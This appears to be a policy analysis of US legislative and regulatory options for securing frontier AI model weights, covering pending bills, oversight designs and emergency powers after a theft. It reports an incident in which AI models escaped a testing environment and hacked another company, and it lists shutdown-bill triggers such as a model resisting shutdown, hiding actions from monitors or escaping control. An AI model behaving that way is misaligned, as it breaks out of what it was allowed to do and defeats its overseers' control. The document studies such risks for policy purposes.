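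One objection is that the proposal duplicates existing rules, since the CIP standards already protect the grid's computers and NERC is already writing standards for data centres. The institute replies that NERC's January 2026 review found that most of the grid's control equipment falls outside the stricter CIP grades, and that NERC's first data-centre standards omit security. That reply seems right for the next two years or so, but it would be weaker if NERC added security soon afterwards, because a data centre could then face two sets of similar requirements.

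A bargain also binds only those who accept it. Existing sites, sites that wait in the ordinary queue and sites that build their own power plants would not have to meet the conditions. More companies are already building their own plants because of the delays, and still more would do so if the security conditions cost too much or the outside assessors worked too slowly.

FERC's legal position is less secure than the proposal needs, because states have traditionally regulated how customers connect and buy power. A federal rule on connections would invite a jurisdictional challenge. As a first step, the institute would accept a policy statement, which FERC could issue faster than a rule. But a policy statement does not bind anyone by itself, and if FERC treated it as binding, the statement would have the same problem as EPA's water memorandum.

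None of the institute's conditions covers how model weights are stored. FERC could add one that does only if it could explain how a stolen model endangers the power supply. It might argue that thieves could use the model to attack power plants, and the cooling tower test gives that argument some support. A court would probably be wary of this argument, because the same reasoning would let an electricity regulator set rules for anything that might help a hacker.

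## Writing a new federal statute for AI security

No federal agency has clear power to set security standards inside an AI company, so a security duty like the one for the electric grid would need an act of Congress. By early December 2026, members had written several bills on frontier AI. Most of them deal with what a model can do and who may release it, and much less with theft. Congress could add a security duty to any of these bills or pass one separately.

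### The bills in Congress

On 2 December Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, according to Targeted News Service. The next day Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act in a release carried by the same service. Rep. Lori Trahan, also a Democrat, has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she introduced in July with Republican Rep. Jay Obernolte. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

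Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared these three bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*, written for the AI policy newsletter Transformer. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing system for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before deployment, including internal deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards. Schiff's bill would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, which makes it a licensing law. Trahan's bill is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards. Schiff's and Trahan's bills both rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that would evaluate the models instead of the government.

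Anthropic has written its own bill, which Politico published in October after a leak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thought it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act overall but praised its provisions on company security. The bill would require developers to maintain "a robust security program", an Anthropic spokesperson said in New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026).

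| Proposal | Status on 5 December 2026 | Who evaluates | Duty to protect weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government staff inside the company | None reported; tests and standards for models |
| MONITOR Act | Announced 3 December | Private verifiers, with approval before release | None reported; tests of models |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised version | Private verifiers | None reported; tests of models |
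| Anthropic's draft | Leaked; company revising it | Private evaluators who can certify themselves | Yes, a security programme |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | In a Senate committee since September 2025 | Department of Energy | None reported; tests of models |

Summaries can miss a clause, especially in a long bill. The June draft behind the FRONTIER Act ran to 269 pages, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It included cybersecurity standards for AI companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The July bill kept the June draft's core provisions on frontier models. The July bill's security provisions were probably thin, since Hashim counted company security among the points on which Anthropic's draft improved on it.

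A regulator might try to use a general power over "safety standards" to require protection against theft. A developer would answer that safety concerns what the model does, and since *Loper Bright* a judge would decide the question without deferring to the agency. Drafters can avoid the dispute by naming theft, much as Congress named cybersecurity in the grid statute. A clause might read:

> The Secretary shall set, by rule, standards to prevent any person from copying, moving or altering the weights of a covered model without authority, whether or not the act interrupts a service.

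The last phrase matters because the grid statute's definition of an incident, and the British reporting duty, depend on disruption.

### RAND's design

Mitch and colleagues designed a regime mainly to protect models from theft, misuse and tampering. They called it SAFE-AI, though it has no connection with the bill of nearly the same name. Congress would pass a statute creating an AI Safety and Security Institute within the Commerce Department, and high-risk developers would go through five steps:

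1. The developer registers its model and assesses its own security.
2. The institute assigns a tier according to risk.
3. The developer submits a security plan.
4. The institute reviews the plan, approves it and inspects the company.
5. The developer faces continuing audits, reports incidents and files a risk report every quarter, while government testers try to break in.

Enforcement would follow a sequence similar to the one for chemical plants. If a developer failed to meet the standards, the institute would require a plan to correct the problem, then impose increasing penalties, and could finally suspend the company's operations. It could also make the failure public.

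The last two sanctions need care. A public notice that a company has weak defences would help a thief choose a target, which is why regulators withheld Duke Energy's name in 2019. Suspending a company's service would leave the weights on the same vulnerable servers. A more useful order would bar the company from training another covered model or require it to move the weights to an approved facility until it fixed the problem.

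The study sets this regime against three others, and its ratings are the researchers' judgements.

| Approach | Source of authority | Security | Likelihood of compliance | Success in limiting burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | New statute | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation for federal use | White House budget office policy and purchasing rules | Medium | Medium | Medium |
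| Industry certification | Agreement among companies | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | None | Low | Low | High |

Authorisation for federal use would extend FedRAMP, the existing approval programme for cloud services. An outside assessor would check the developer, and the General Services Administration could withdraw approval. The government could start this without new legislation, and section 1513 of the defence act already takes a similar approach for the Pentagon. But the tiers of requirements would depend partly on the sensitivity of the government's data. If an agency used a very capable model only to summarise public documents, its developer might face light requirements, even though a spy would want the model just as much.

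Under industry certification, companies would set up a consortium with committees for standards, disputes and compliance. The consortium would list certified developers in a public registry and could remove those that failed to meet the standards. A company that never joined would risk only its reputation. That is a weak sanction because few customers choose an AI model based on how well its developer protects the weights.

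The researchers do not name one best option. They think strict government standards may be warranted if frontier AI could eventually cause catastrophic harm, while lighter schemes may be enough if the risk is more moderate. The choice is somewhat easier for model theft. A thief can target the least secure company with a good model, so a scheme that lets companies opt out could miss the one that most needs it.

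### Which companies, and which agency

The July version of the FRONTIER Act defined a frontier developer as any company that had used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, including operations used for later substantial modifications. The summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes two higher tiers, based on how much the company and its affiliates had spent on AI development over the previous 36 months.

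Spending is a better test of which developers a security statute should cover than the revenue threshold in the three state laws, which misses capable developers with few customers. A drafter would still have to stop a company from moving its costs to a partner outside its corporate group.

A statute that binds only the company that trained the model would leave another gap, because many developers keep their weights on a cloud company's machines, where the cloud company's staff and suppliers may be able to reach them. The law could instead require protection for every usable copy of covered weights, whoever holds it. The developer and the cloud company could divide the work by contract, but the regulator could inspect and penalise either.

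Congress also has to choose an agency, and its members disagree:

- **Commerce**, in the three main bills and RAND's design. It houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, and the office that controls exports of technology.
- **Energy**, in the bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. Its laboratories have decades of experience guarding nuclear secrets.
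- **Homeland Security**, in a bill that would let it order a company to shut down a model, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Its staff ran the chemical security scheme, and CISA's testers already try to break into government networks.
- **A new Cabinet department**, in a bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported that the same bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence.

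The Department of Energy seems strongest at protecting secrets and the Department of Homeland Security at inspecting private sites, but neither department's main work is testing AI models. The Department of Commerce could borrow testers from CISA, which gave TSA technical advice when it wrote the pipeline directives. A new department would take the longest to staff and would have to settle disputes about its role before it inspected anyone.

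Whichever agency Congress picks will need the capacity to enforce the statute. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposals for federal rules, argues that a requirement that depends on CAISI is only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up with every new frontier model. If Congress created a duty without funding inspections, the agency would probably have too few inspectors, as happened under the health privacy law.

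### Who sets the standard and who checks it

The government would set the standards under the SAFE AI Act, but Anthropic's leaked draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Hashim considers this indefensible in a bill that would also override state laws, because only another act of Congress could then strengthen the rules. The objection is especially strong for security, since attack methods change much faster than Congress legislates.

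*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes another way to divide the work. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly publish a scale of AI hazards within six months, with required safeguards for each level. The scale is modelled on biosafety rules, which set a laboratory's containment requirements according to how dangerous the germ is. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Theft is not one of the hazards, but protecting model weights would fit naturally among the safeguards. Basing the levels on a model's measured abilities would also avoid the weaknesses of basing them on the number of training operations.

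The bills differ more over who should do the checking. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the FRONTIER Act, wants licensed private verifiers because they could recruit former AI company engineers, insurance veterans and experts from the world's AI safety institutes, whom the government has trouble paying enough. But the developer would usually be the verifier's customer. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". The website scanners in the payment card study seem to have had much the same incentive to go easy on their customers.

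The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are only about five frontier labs, so government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a market of private assessors from nothing. This argument is even stronger for security, because government testers can draw on classified intelligence. Government evaluators stationed inside a company, as in the SAFE AI Act, could also see how researchers actually handle the model weights, though they would need different skills from people who test models.

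### The penalty and the start date

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would fine companies at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Over a year, the minimum fine would total $365 million, equal to about 1.8 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion and 73 per cent for one that takes in $500 million. A fine set as a share of revenue would put similar pressure on both, but the law would also need a minimum fine for companies with little revenue and a lot of money from investors.

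The SAFE AI Act would include civil penalties and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). That liability would not obviously cover harm from a stolen model, because a thief who uses one to attack a hospital intends the attack. Congress would have to write a separate rule on whether victims can sue a developer that lost its weights through carelessness. Letting them sue would make developers bear some of the harm to others that they can now ignore, but proving which copy of a model an attacker used could be very hard.

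The bills' start dates vary widely. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, apart from a power to issue emergency orders. If Congress passed it in June 2027, most duties would begin in December 2028. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up its testing programme.

A security law could phase in its requirements at two speeds. Basic controls such as two-factor authentication, removal of old accounts and an inventory of every copy of the weights need no new research, and Congress could require developers to adopt them within 90 days. Requirements for agency-approved security plans and penetration tests would have to wait until the agency had hired people to evaluate them. The SAFE AI draft and the other bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so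 their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control the next Congress, which may help, but a bill would still need the president's signature.

The last choice is whether to override state laws. The June draft would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators also wanted to override the states while imposing a duty of care on AI companies. Overriding the states would sacrifice little security if a federal security standard replaced their clause on unreleased weights, and more if the federal law only provided for model testing.

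### A NERC for AI

Congress could instead let the developers write their own binding standards, as it did for the grid. RAND's certification consortium already has most of what this would require. To turn it into a NERC equivalent, Congress would make membership compulsory for covered developers, give a federal agency the power to approve the standards and order new ones, and let the consortium fine its members, subject to review. Fees on developers could pay for it.

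If industry drafted the standards, as it does for electricity, the work would be done by people who know how model weights move through a company's systems, and the agency would not have to hire all of them. But the AI industry lacks much of what made this arrangement work for electricity.

Careful utilities wanted penalties for careless ones because their networks are connected. AI developers compete for the same customers, and if one developer's model weights are stolen, the others may even gain business. Developers do share some risks. A stolen model could become a cheap competitor to all of them, a public disaster could lead to harsh rules for the whole industry, and a break-in at one cloud company could expose several developers at once. These risks give them reasons to cooperate, but they are less immediate than a blackout spreading from one utility to another.

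The small number of AI developers is also a problem. Under NERC's two-thirds rule, four of five developers would have to approve a standard, so any two could block it. Congress could add votes for cloud companies, security researchers and large customers, or let the agency write the standard itself after a failed ballot.

An agency supervising so few companies also needs an intermediary less, and the grid's record suggests that such intermediaries are slow.

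### Rivals writing rules together

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies may write technical standards together, but they can break the law if they use a standard to shut out a rival. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that steel companies had no immunity from antitrust law when they packed a standards meeting with recruits to vote down a competing plastic product.

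An AI committee could go wrong in a similar way. If most of its members sold access to models and kept the weights private, they could define publishing weights as a security failure, which would ban the business model of competitors that give theirs away. Some security experts might sincerely favour that rule, so a court would find it hard to tell whether the members were motivated by security or by a wish to exclude competitors.

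AI companies now face legal risk even for what their leaders say in public. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slower pace of AI development, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). A slowdown would limit what the companies sell, so it is a much more obvious target for such a lawsuit than a shared rule about passwords. But limits on copying weights or on outbound traffic can also delay products, and a cautious company lawyer might not want engineers agreeing on them with rivals.

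Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce asked in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Federal supervision is probably a better protection against antitrust suits than a broad exemption. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court protected the exchange's fixed commissions from an antitrust suit because the Securities and Exchange Commission had the power to supervise them. A statute for AI could require the agency to approve each standard after public comment and send an official to every committee meeting. If the agency wrote the standards itself and took comments from developers separately, much of the antitrust problem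 would disappear, which is another reason to prefer RAND's regime.

### The companies and their critics

The largest developers now ask for federal rules. OpenAI's proposals rely on private assessors and liability for severe harms, with no blanket exemption. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that OpenAI states the liability as a single principle and leaves others to turn it into a workable standard. OpenAI has also endorsed the three state laws.

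Anthropic's draft would make it harder for the government to act against a model. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department. The court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

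Anthropic's court procedure would work badly for a security duty. An inspector who finds that anyone on the office network can copy the weights needs to order a repair that day, and the company can appeal afterwards, as pipeline operators can. Some caution about executive power is still understandable from Anthropic, which had to shut off two models in one evening in June.

Amodei went further in November, calling in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term describes rules that serve the companies they regulate, usually because those companies helped write them.

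The concern that security rules favour incumbents is serious, because security costs are largely fixed and fall hardest on small companies. It is strongest for a licensing law such as Schiff's, since a newcomer would need approval before it could sell anything, and the leading companies could more easily bear the delay. A security duty that applied only above a high level of spending would exempt most newcomers. It would still favour incumbents if they chose the required controls and already had them in place.

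Capture can also produce rules that are too weak. A federal law that required little of developers and overrode state laws would suit the largest companies and attract far fewer complaints about burden. Drafters can reduce both risks by keeping the agency in charge of the standard, publishing the comments that companies submit on it, and requiring a government break-in test that developers cannot write themselves.

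## Whether a major theft of model weights would bring emergency mandates

Congress had not passed any of these bills by early December 2026, but a disaster could change that, as the 2003 blackout did for the grid. TSA moved even faster after the Colonial attack, issuing its first pipeline order about three weeks later. The attack made people want action, and TSA already had the power to act. A major theft of model weights would probably cause a weaker shock, and no agency has comparable power over AI developers.

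### Thefts and leaks so far

As of early December 2026, no leading American developer appears to have publicly confirmed that an outsider stole the weights of a model it was keeping private. The known cases are smaller. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that the engineer took secrets about its Grok model before a planned move to OpenAI.

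In the most serious case, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Over about a year, Ding had copied confidential files on Google's AI chips and data-centre software to a personal account. The files did not contain model weights, but an employee who can copy such files unnoticed for a year could perhaps copy weights too.

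A company can also copy a model by distillation, which means training its own model on the answers, and sometimes the written reasoning, of a stronger one. It can do this without breaking in, by opening accounts and asking questions as a customer. CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns that used hundreds of throwaway or resold accounts, false identities and up to millions of prompts. In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that six Chinese AI companies had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

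Someone who steals a model's weights gets the model itself, while a company that distils it gets an imitation and still has to pay for training. Developers can make distillation harder by checking customers' identities and looking for suspicious patterns of questions, but neither measure would stop an engineer from copying the weights.

Congress's response to distillation has been mild. In October Reps. Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, proposed the AI Cyber Defense Act, which would direct NIST to write voluntary standards against distillation by organisations from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack, because developers of open models often build on one another's work legitimately. Harrigan told CyberScoop that foreign rivals could copy American progress for 5 to 10 per cent of the cost. If lawmakers respond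 to such a loss with voluntary standards, they might not do much more about a theft of weights that doesn't disrupt people's lives, although the theft would clearly be a crime.

### Would the public find out?

Colonial could not hide the attack on it because it had shut down its pipeline. An AI developer might not notice a theft of weights, and if it did, it could often keep the theft secret. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. The company told its staff but not the public or the FBI, and the breach became public only through press reports in July 2024.

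The law would not always require a developer to disclose a theft. California's AI law requires a report on stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. A publicly traded company must tell investors about a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, but the US attorney general can delay the notice for national security reasons. If an intelligence agency discovered the theft by spying on the thief, the government might also want to keep the theft secret to protect its source.

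Even an incident with an outside victim can come out slowly. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (O'Brien 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*). Hugging Face announced the intrusion itself, without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI reportedly took ten days to tell the company (James 2026, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*). The FBI declined to comment, and others called for more transparency (Combs 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). After a theft of weights, the only victim would be the developer, so there might be no outside company to raise the alarm.

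### Would ordinary people feel the harm?

Drivers who could not buy gasoline noticed the Colonial Pipeline shutdown, but chatbot users would notice nothing if a spy copied the model's weights. Telephone customers likewise noticed nothing during Salt Typhoon, an espionage campaign that led to one binding ruling, which the FCC withdrew ten months later.

If criminals posted the stolen weights online, or someone used them to attack a hospital, the public would see the damage, though perhaps months after the theft. A theft by a foreign state is less likely to create public pressure for mandates, because the state gains by keeping it secret.

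Visible harm matters less than the Colonial Pipeline case suggests. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models over fears that they would be diverted to foreign military intelligence, before the public had felt any harm. Attacks on water systems that summer forced residents of one town to save water, but EPA gained no new power to bind utilities. Commerce could act because it had a statute to rely on, which EPA lacked.

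### What followed the July break-in

The Hugging Face attack is the best available test of how a shock affects policy when no agency already has the power to respond. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Reps. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a shutdown. A draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure, so the incident probably sped up or publicised an existing proposal. Similarly, utilities had agreed on the text of the grid statute years before the blackout that got it passed.

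The bill would work as follows:

1. Within 90 days, CISA would write rules requiring covered companies to be able to stop their models, cut off users and shut the models down.
2. A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident.
3. If DHS found that such an incident had occurred, it could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, after consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence.
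4. The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If DHS did not answer within five days, the request would fail.
5. A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

The bill might not cover the attack that drew attention to it. A covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes, and OpenAI's models were being tested when they escaped. DHS could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that a test is no longer controlled once the model breaks into another company. But the bill does not define "structured testing", so that exception might still apply.

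The coverage rules leave another gap because they apply only to systems that a company offers to others and that earned at least $500 million the year before. Read literally, they would exclude unreleased models, including one involved in the attack, and models in their first year on sale, though CISA could change the definitions by rule.

On 30 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu said that month that Congress could pass it in the lame-duck session, before the new Congress starts in early January. If Congress does not pass it by then, Lieu will have to reintroduce it, but from a stronger position, because House Democrats have elected Lieu to their fourth-ranking post and will control the chamber.

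Other responses also fell short of a mandate. On 16 September, groups including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund argued in a letter to Senate leaders, posted on ARI's website (ARI, 2026), that the summer's incidents made binding government standards necessary. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared House committees but none had reached the floor. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. On 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, AI executives signed the voluntary accord with President Trump, who had called AI safety warnings a "hoax" earlier that month.

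Congress might respond more strongly to a theft by China than to a software test gone wrong, since members of both parties worry about losing the technological lead. But the administration has leaned towards voluntary measures even where it sees a security problem. Earlier drafts of its June order on advanced models would have given the government access to some models for 90 days before release, and the final version cut that to 30 days, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026).

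### A theft under the law of December 2026

Suppose a developer confirms on Monday 7 December 2026 that a foreign intelligence service has copied all the weights of an unreleased model, and the news becomes public that day.

In the first week, the FBI could open a criminal investigation and seek search warrants. CISA and the NSA could offer to help find the intruder, but the company could decline. CISA could issue a binding directive to federal agencies that use the developer's services, but not to the developer itself.

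The strongest power available that week would be an export-control letter like the June one. The Commerce Department could require a licence before the company sent the weights abroad or gave any foreign national access to them. The letter might reduce the risk of a second theft, but it would also lock out foreign engineers who might be needed to trace the first. It would cause less disruption than the June letter did, because an unreleased model has no customers who would lose access.

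In the first month after a theft, the Commerce Department could use the Defense Production Act to make developers report how they protect their weights, as President Biden ordered in 2023. Most of that act lapses unless Congress renews it, so this would depend on a renewal being in force. The Treasury could freeze the American assets of the people responsible under a 2015 executive order on hacking that covers stolen trade secrets. The president could also declare an emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 and block dealings with foreign companies that used the model. Judges would probably be reluctant to let the president use that law to require security controls, because it concerns foreign threats and transactions, and the Supreme Court held in February 2026 that it does not authorise tariffs.

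Federal agencies could put security terms in new AI contracts, but changing an existing contract would usually need the company's agreement. California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million if the developer had broken its own published framework. The White House could also ask all the leading developers for new pledges, and would probably do that first.

In the first year after a theft, the Commerce Department could write a permanent rule on exporting weights. Officials could start from the rule that the Biden administration published in January 2025, which the Trump administration said that May it would rescind. The Pentagon could finish the AI security framework that Congress ordered in section 1513 and write it into contracts.

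Only Congress could create a general duty to protect weights. If it passed the July version of the FRONTIER Act on 7 March 2027, three months after a theft was confirmed, the Commerce Department would have until early September to issue minimum requirements. Developers would not need to have their security frameworks in place until March 2028, 15 months after the theft was confirmed.

| Time after the theft | What officials could order | Legal power | What they could not order |
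|---|---|---|---|
| Week one | Licences for exporting the weights and for access by foreign nationals | Export Control Reform Act | Safer storage, or a search of the company's network without its consent or a warrant |
| Month one | Reports from developers on their security; frozen assets for the thieves | Defense Production Act, if in force; sanctions law | Repairs to the weaknesses that the reports reveal |
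| Year one | Security conditions on exports and defence contracts | Export and procurement law | A minimum standard for every developer, without a new statute |

None of these powers would let officials order other developers to look for the same intruder. This is a serious gap, because a state that has stolen one company's weights may already be inside another's systems. No order could recover the stolen copy either, so the government could protect only future models and weights that had not been stolen.

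### Emergency powers in the pending bills

The shutdown bill would add little after a theft. The incidents it covers include a model interfering with a shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage through unintended conduct, or escaping its developer's control. A model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights would count as an escape, but a spy copying them would not. Even if CISA widened the definition, the main remedy would be to shut down the developer's copy, and the thief could still run the stolen one elsewhere.

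The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts the copying of weights as a critical safety incident, which developers would have to report to the Commerce Department even if nobody was hurt. Large developers would also have to explain in their published frameworks how they secure nonpublic weights. The three state laws have a similar clause, but under this bill a federal official would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a developer could not comply by promising very little.

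The bill's emergency power is less suited to theft. The Commerce Department could restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The definition mentions how a developer stores a model, but the power to issue orders does not. The text still seems to allow the department to forbid staff to use a model until specified security measures are in place. The developer would answer that the danger came from the thief's copy, not from its own use.

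| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's leaked draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | DHS | Commerce Department | A federal court, at Commerce's request |
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Does theft by a spy qualify? | No | Only if it makes the developer's own use of the model dangerous | Probably not by itself |
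| How long an order lasts | No expiry date | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | Set by the court |
| Highest daily penalty for defying an order | $20 million | $10 million | Not known |

The trigger in Anthropic's draft comes from Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). The SAFE AI Act would also allow emergency orders.

A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act lasts at most 45 days, and the department must issue a final order before it lapses. A developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the department then has 30 days to decide. If both used all their time, the department would have five days left to issue the final order. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that each renewal would need a new finding. TSA's pipeline directives, by comparison, have usually run for a year.

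The July bill would also take away a federal power by making its section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from another improvised letter like the one in June. But if a theft raised that kind of risk, the Commerce Department could no longer use export controls on that ground and would have to rely on section 8, which is poorly suited to theft. The department might give a different reason for using export controls, such as preventing further diversion abroad, but the developer could then ask a court whether that was the real reason.

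### Writing the order before the theft

Congress could instead give an agency a narrow emergency power over weight security and tell it to draft the first order in advance. The agency could take public comment on the draft while nothing was wrong, and issue it on the day of a confirmed theft. Much of it would not depend on the details of the attack. A draft might require every covered developer to:

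- stop making new copies of its most capable models' weights, and report every existing copy within 72 hours
- preserve its access records, so that an intruder cannot erase the evidence
- let a government team search its systems for the same attacker within two weeks
- delete unneeded copies, or move them to better protected systems, within 30 days

Developers could rehearse these steps, and the agency could decide in advance who is covered and which officials have the security clearances to visit. TSA's first pipeline directive was similarly modest and caused far less trouble than the second, which prescribed technical measures.

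Critics can reply that hastily written orders fit badly. TSA had to rewrite much of its second directive within a year, and the June export letter cut off customers the Commerce Department had not meant to reach. Drafting in advance would reduce this problem but not remove it, because a draft from 2027 might name storage systems that developers had replaced by 2029. A yearly review would help, as would leaving technical measures out of the first order.

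The other complaint is that emergency orders last too long. TSA was still renewing its pipeline directives five years after the Colonial Pipeline attack. An expiry date could prevent this, but the right length depends on what the order requires. Ninety days is enough time to stop copying and search for an intruder but not to build a secure facility, and a company that expected the order to lapse might not start building one. An agency could use the emergency order only for the immediate steps and begin notice and comment on lasting standards the same week.

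Opponents of shutdown powers also worry about businesses that rely on these models, a concern that TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises about the Lieu bill. A security order would disrupt customers much less, because the developer could keep its service running while reducing the number of copies of the weights.

A stronger objection is that an official could abuse a standing emergency power to harass a company. In August 2026 a federal judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and an emergency power could be used in the same way. Congress could limit the power to confirmed thefts, require the same order for every covered developer, and give courts a quick way to review it. Those limits would make the power less useful against a theft that officials suspected but could not prove, and many thefts of weights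 might never be confirmed.
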